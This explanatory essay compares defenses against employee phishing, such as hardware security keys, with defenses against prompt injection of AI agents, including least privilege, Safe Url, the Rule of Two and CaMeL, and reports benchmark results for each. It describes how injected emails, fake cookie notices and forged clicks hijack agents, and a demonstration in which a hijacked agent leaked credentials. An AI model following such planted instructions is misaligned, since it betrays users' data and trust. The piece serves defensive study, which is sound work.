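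Identical agents share their weaknesses, so an attack may also produce no alert for the developer to investigate. If 100 copies of an agent with the same probes receive an injection that the probes cannot detect, none of them will flag it. Some copies may happen to ignore the instruction, but if they just finish the user's task, the developer gets no warning. Developers could train agents to report planted instructions as well as ignore them, and could have a different model check a sample of what the agents read. The second model would help only to the extent that its weaknesses differed from the agents', and even a model from another company may have the same ones.

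## Whether limiting what a deceived person or agent can do works

When filters and reports both miss an attack, the damage depends on what the deceived employee or agent can do. Employers have one nearly perfect limit of this kind, a login that a deceived employee cannot give away, and it disrupts ordinary work very little. Some limits for agents also stop nearly every injection in tests, but they disrupt ordinary work much more by keeping agents from finishing some of it.

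### A login tied to its site

A password works for whoever types it, and so does a one-time code from a phone while it is valid. An attacker who collects the code on a fake login page can enter it on the real one within seconds.

A hardware security key is a small device that holds a login secret the employee can't be tricked into revealing. When the employee registers it with a website, the device generates two linked numbers. The site stores one, the public key, and the other, the private key, never leaves the device. At each login, the site sends a new random challenge. The browser passes this to the device along with the address of the site it is really connected to. Once the employee touches the device, it signs both with the private key for that site, and the site checks the signature against the public key. A passkey works the same way but is usually stored on a phone or computer.

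However convincing a phishing page looks, the browser gives the device the page's actual address. The device has no private key for that address, so the login fails even if the employee is deceived. Each signature is valid for only one address and one challenge. An app that generates codes can't offer this protection because it can't see which site its user is visiting, as *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) points out.

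A phishing attack on Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tested whether a company can stay protected after its employees are deceived (Cloudflare, 2022). In July 2022, at least 76 employees received a text message linking to a copy of the company's login page. The page immediately relayed each password to the attacker and then asked for a one-time code, a method that would have defeated the second factor at most companies. Three employees entered their passwords, but the attacker's attempts to log in failed because every Cloudflare application required a security key.

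Cloudflare's other defenses helped, but they didn't stop every employee from falling for the message. The attacker had registered the fake address less than 40 minutes earlier, and some employees clicked before the company's filter blocked it. Staff began reporting the message within about a minute. Only about 4% of the employees who received it gave away a password, but without the keys, one password would have been enough to let the attacker in. Twilio, another technology company, was breached in a very similar attack around the same time. The two companies may have differed in more than their logins, and Cloudflare sells some of the products it credits, but the failed login attempts are direct evidence that the keys worked.

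Google's experience covers many more people. In July 2018, the company told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. Google didn't say how many accounts were taken over when employees used one-time codes, so the size of the improvement is unknown, and a company can count only the takeovers it discovers. Employees may also have kept falling for phishing emails. TechBeacon's *Google claims to validate U2F internally. Is phishing's end near?* quotes Joseph Steinberg's more careful description, that security keys "do not stop phishing - they render it impotent".

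Doerfler and colleagues compared kinds of second factor using real attacks on Google accounts in early 2018. When someone enters the right password but the login looks suspicious, Google asks for another proof of identity. The researchers examined 50,867 of these requests to phishers and 453 to attackers targeting a particular person.

| Proof of identity | Phishing attempts stopped | Targeted attempts stopped |
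|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% (±28 points) | 2 of 2 |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Code in a text message | 96% | 76% |
| Code from an app | 94% (±7 points) | too few cases |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 92% | too few cases |
| User's phone number | 26% | 50% (±20 points) |
| Place of the last login | 10% | too few cases |

The table has the least evidence for security keys, because very few of these attackers encountered one. On these data alone, the true share of phishing attempts that keys stop could be as low as 72%. The way keys work and what happened at Google and Cloudflare are better reasons to believe the 100% figure. The other figures may be somewhat too high, because an attempt also counts as stopped if the attacker gave up or asked for a different kind of proof. Phishers asked for a different kind in over a third of the cases involving codes or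 prompts.

Security keys cause some inconvenience. Google users who had chosen two-factor login completed 67% of requests for a key, compared with 82% of requests for a texted code. Nearly everyone who tried to use their key succeeded, so the main problem was probably that people didn't have it with them. A basic key cost $20 in 2018, and an employee who has one can do everything they could do before.

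### What a key leaves open

A key protects only the login. Once an employee has logged in, the website gives the browser a session cookie, a string that stands in for the login until it expires. Some phishing kits obtain the cookie by relaying the whole login. DomainTools describes one that gets past traditional second factors to steal Microsoft 365 sessions. A key defeats this relay, but it can't stop malicious software on the employee's computer from copying the cookie later. The page in the Cloudflare attack was also designed to download a program that would give the attacker control of the computer. No employee reached that step, and Cloudflare expected its other software to block the program. Google makes a stolen session less useful by asking employees for their keys again at various points during the day, depending on how sensitive the application is.

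The fallback for a lost key may be weaker than the key. If the site accepts a texted code instead, an attacker can claim to have lost the key. In the study by Doerfler and colleagues, Google offered only the strongest kind of proof available for an account and did not offer an easier one to anyone who failed it. This stopped attackers from switching to a weaker check, but it could lock a real user out until they got back to a familiar device or network.

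An employee can also let an attacker in through the genuine site. A malicious app might use the mail provider's real consent page to ask for permission to read the employee's mail. The key works correctly when the employee logs in, but once the employee clicks "allow", the app receives its own access, which may last after the employee logs out. Employers can prevent this by letting staff connect only apps that an administrator has approved.

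Fraudulent payments are the hardest of these problems because the person making the payment is who they appear to be. A spending limit caps the loss whatever the employee believes, as in OpenAI's customer service comparison. The limit has to cover totals as well as single payments. A cap of $5,000 per payment still allows ten payments of $5,000, and the simulated fraudsters in the SEA experiments used a series of growing requests against agents.

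An employer can require a second person's approval for payments above the limit. Suppose two employees would each approve 10% of fraudulent invoices. If they judge independently, only 1% get through. But if the second employee sees the same forged invoice with the first employee's approval on it, the share may stay close to 10%. The second check works best when it uses different information, such as a call to the supplier on a number the company already had. Requiring it only for large payments also keeps the requests rare, which helps people take them seriously.

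### Limits on an agent's access

An agent usually works in accounts it is already logged in to, so a secure login does not prevent an injection from reaching the agent's tools. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorized to do there.

The traditional defense is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. An agent that summarizes mail needs to read messages but not send them, and an injection cannot use a tool the agent does not have. A sandbox similarly restricts code by running it in an isolated environment with only the files and connections the developer allows. Applications that ChatGPT creates run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks the user about it.

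OpenAI also analyzes agents in terms of sources and sinks. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous once that happens, such as sending data to a third party. An attack needs both, so a developer who can't remove the source can try to control the sink.

Loading a web address is an easily overlooked way for an agent to leak private information. The address can contain data as well as a destination, so even loading an image can leak it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted websites is not enough, because some reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere and a strict list would produce so many false alarms that people would learn to click through them.

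OpenAI's safeguard, Safe Url, checks the exact address instead. An independent crawler compiles an index of public web addresses without access to any user's conversations or accounts. An address in this index is therefore unlikely to contain the user's private data, and the agent may load it automatically. For any other address, the software either tells the agent to try something else or shows the user a warning.

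This is the closest thing an agent has to a security key. The software checks a fact about one kind of action without having to detect a lie, so an attacker gains nothing by writing a more persuasive injection. The check should also rarely interrupt users, because most pages that people want an agent to read are public, though a private link to a shared document would probably cause a warning. But the protection is narrow. OpenAI says it covers quiet leaks through the address itself, and that the page may still contain false information or harmful instructions.

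Meta has proposed a broader limit. Its Rule of Two, in the wording that Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces, applies until agents can reliably detect and refuse injections. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

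The rule resembles Willison's warning about private data, untrusted content and outside communication, but it also covers an agent that deletes or alters things without sending anything. An ordinary email assistant, the example in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), has all three properties because it reads new messages from various senders, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with human approval.

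A developer could comply by having the assistant write drafts and leaving the user to send them. This adds little work for a user who sends five replies a day, but one who sends 200 has much more to do and may stop reading the drafts. An agent with only two of the properties can also still do harm. The diagram in Conffab's article labels every pair "Safe", but an agent with no private data that reads web pages and posts in public could still post whatever an attacker wanted. Meta's stated aim is only to avoid the most severe consequences.

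### An email task in CaMeL

All these limits restrict which tools an agent has or where its data can go. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, also restricts which text can influence the choice of tools. It builds on a design by Willison that divides the agent's work between two models.

Suppose a user writes, "Email Bob that the meeting is at 3 p.m. His address is in one of last week's messages." The first model, the planner, sees this request and a description of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program, much like an example from Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*:

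```
messages = read_inbox("last week")
address = reader_model("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_email(address, "The meeting is at 3 p.m.")
```

The plan is now fixed, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries it out. The first line fetches the messages and stores them where the planner can't see them. The second passes them to the other model, the reader, which has no tools and must return something in the form of an email address. The third sends the email.

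Suppose one of the messages contains an injection telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The reader may be completely deceived, but it can't forward anything. The program contains no line that forwards mail, and the planner can't add one because it never reads the message. The list of possible actions stays the same however the attacker words the injection, a property security researchers call control-flow integrity.

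The attacker can still corrupt the data. The injection might cause the reader to return the attacker's address as Bob's, and the interpreter would then send a correctly planned email to the wrong person. CaMeL deals with this by attaching permissions, called capabilities, to every value, which record where the value came from and who may read it. The address's capabilities show that it came from the inbox by way of the reader, while those of the text about the meeting show that it came from the user.

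Before the interpreter uses a tool, it runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, the values and their permissions, then allows or denies the action. If the email had a confidential file attached, a policy could check whether the recipient was allowed to read it. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a stricter policy that forbids direct messages to any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. Applied to email, that policy would stop the message from reaching the attacker, but it would also stop it from reaching Bob, because his real address came from the same inbox. The developer would have to let the user confirm the address or have the planner look it up in the user's contacts.

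CaMeL checks each policy only when the program reaches the relevant step. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole program before any of it runs. For instance, a company could require an agent to get the security team's approval before disconnecting a computer from the network, much as it might require a second approver for large payments. If the program has no approval step, the check rejects it and reports the missing step to the planner, so the agent doesn't work for an hour before the rule stops it.

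### Security and finished tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in the original tests on AgentDojo's simulated tasks, CaMeL eliminated nearly all injections with comparable performance on the user's tasks. Tests in 2026 confirmed the security but found a larger drop in task performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but the agent finished only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. With the paper's own design, also called SecureClaw, the agent finished 59, and the attack success rate was low but higher than CaMeL's.

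*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses against an adaptive attacker that could see only whether each injection had succeeded. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. DRIFT, which limits the agent to a planned series of actions but relies partly on a model's judgment, was less secure. On GPT-4o-mini, 2.6% of static attacks and 6.4% of adaptive attacks succeeded against it. Two other designs, Progent and ROPE, reduced completion of ordinary tasks by at most seven percentage points. Progent restricts tool calls to what the user's request seems to need, and 7.7% of adaptive attacks succeeded against it on GPT-4o-mini. ROPE, by some of the same researchers as *AutoDojo*, checks whether sensitive details can be traced back to the user.

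Part of CaMeL's drop in performance comes from poor tool documentation. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of what the tool returns. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add these descriptions to get reasonable results. A developer needs to do this only once per tool. Differences in documentation may help explain why the studies disagree about how much performance drops.

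Peters-Gill and colleagues mainly tested whether CaMeL still works when several agents share a task. They split AgentDojo's tools among specialized agents under a coordinating agent and ran 949 combinations of task and injection on each model.

| Model | Attack success rate without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
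| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all worked the same way. The coordinator included untrusted text from one agent in its instructions to the next, which treated those instructions as coming from its user. Something similar happens when an employee trusts a phishing email because a colleague forwarded it. Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' extension of CaMeL, prevents these attacks by sending instructions and data between agents separately.

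In a different test, of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of tasks finished by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the agent discovered partway through that it needed a step the plan did not include. An agent under CaMeL can't add the step, as an ordinary agent would, because it can only follow the program it already has.

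For the strongest models, CaMeL seems a poor tradeoff on these results. With GPT-5.5, an agent would finish noticeably fewer tasks, and the attack success rate was already zero without CaMeL. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than general resistance, and adaptive attackers have breached strong models in most of the coding scenarios they tried. CaMeL offers assurance that a new injection cannot add an action to the plan. The value of that assurance depends on what the agent could do if hijacked.

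The assurance about data is weaker because it depends on the policies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that contain false data instead of instructions. They succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with normal policies and never against a strict version, which also tracks indirect influence. Suppose a plan sends a report to Ann if an email is marked urgent and to Ben if not. Both names come from the user, so they look trustworthy, but whoever wrote the email decides which one the agent uses. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that CaMeL's standard interpreter misses some influence of this kind. In *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), another design kept the adaptive attack success rate on AgentDojo at zero, but the researchers assumed an ideal policy for each task, which somebody would have to write in practice.

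### Why a key costs less

A security key and CaMeL both use ordinary software to enforce a rule, but the security key's rule restricts legitimate work less. Every login has the same correct form, so one check of the site's address works for every employee without limiting what they can do afterward. There is no equivalent check for an agent's actions, because whether it should email a certain person or delete a certain file depends on the task.

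Ma and colleagues found that this matters most when the user leaves the decision to outside text, such as by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. With no defense, static attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of these tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two kinds of more specific request. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at 11% or below for all three kinds. For many of the open-ended tasks, Progent and DRIFT did this by permitting only tools that read information. That stops the agent from carrying out an item an attacker has added to the list, but it would also stop the agent from carrying out the genuine items unless it later received wider permissions.

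AgentDojo is also a favorable setting for CaMeL, because its tools have clear purposes and its tasks need only short plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner had to prepare for every window, pop-up and failed click it might encounter, without seeing any of them. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo. Leading models kept at most 57% of their unrestricted performance, although some small open models improved.

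Policies are also much harder to write for such agents. An email tool has a clear purpose, and a rule can refer to the recipient. The effect of a click, however, depends on what is displayed at that point on the screen. Shell commands are also hard to write rules for, because they can do almost anything the user can. *INFUSE* (2026) tested Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL on shell tasks with five models, and neither reduced attacks by an amount clearly distinguishable from chance. Progent also cut the share of useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. They caution that the result applies only to their adaptations.

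Containment therefore has few drawbacks when the dangerous action is narrow and easy to describe, whether a person or an agent performs it. A refund cap and Safe Url both restrict actions of this kind. The dangerous actions open to an agent with general control of a computer are broader and harder to describe, and this kind of agent can also do the most for its user.

### Harm within the limits

No restriction on an agent's tools protects a user from a false answer. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the morning's emails, and one email causes the model reading them to report falsely that a supplier has changed its bank account. Under CaMeL, the interpreter fetches the emails, gets the summary and displays it, as planned. The user then pays the supplier using the new account details. The software could warn that the summary depends on outside text, but that warning would appear on every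 inbox summary, and users would soon ignore it.

The agent may also do harm with an action it is allowed to take. A payment to a fraudster may fall below the spending limit, and an agent with permission to edit a folder may delete the wrong file in it. Foerster and colleagues showed that an attacker can also choose which branch of the planner's own plan the agent follows. Their agents had a standard routine for closing website cookie notices. An advertisement that imitated such a notice could get the agent to click on it and open the attacker's site while still following its plan. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model to check the first, but they developed attacks that exploited weaknesses in both defenses.

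### Missing limits in 2026

Many agents lack even basic limits. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, that Manifold Security demonstrated in July 2026. The extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click came from the user. Another extension could fake a click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. No text had deceived the model, so better training against injections would not have helped. CaMeL would not have helped either, because it trusts whatever arrives as the user's request. Manifold considered the flaw critical for people who had turned off requests for approval, because Claude then read the data silently.

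A demonstration by Zenity Labs in October used a real injection and did far more damage. According to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), the researchers attacked one publicly accessible agent on Amazon's platform for company agents and got it to reveal its temporary credentials. The agent could obtain these from an internal service because the platform had not isolated it properly. One agent's credentials should have given little access, but the platform's default settings let each agent read, change and delete every other agent in the same account and region. The researchers could read private conversations and alter the agents' long-term memory so that a hijacking would persist.

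Either proper isolation or least privilege would have contained most of this. The agent would have had no credentials to reveal if it had been properly isolated, and least privilege would have restricted the credentials to opening only one agent. The credentials also worked for anyone who had them, as a password does. Security keys removed that weakness from employees' logins.
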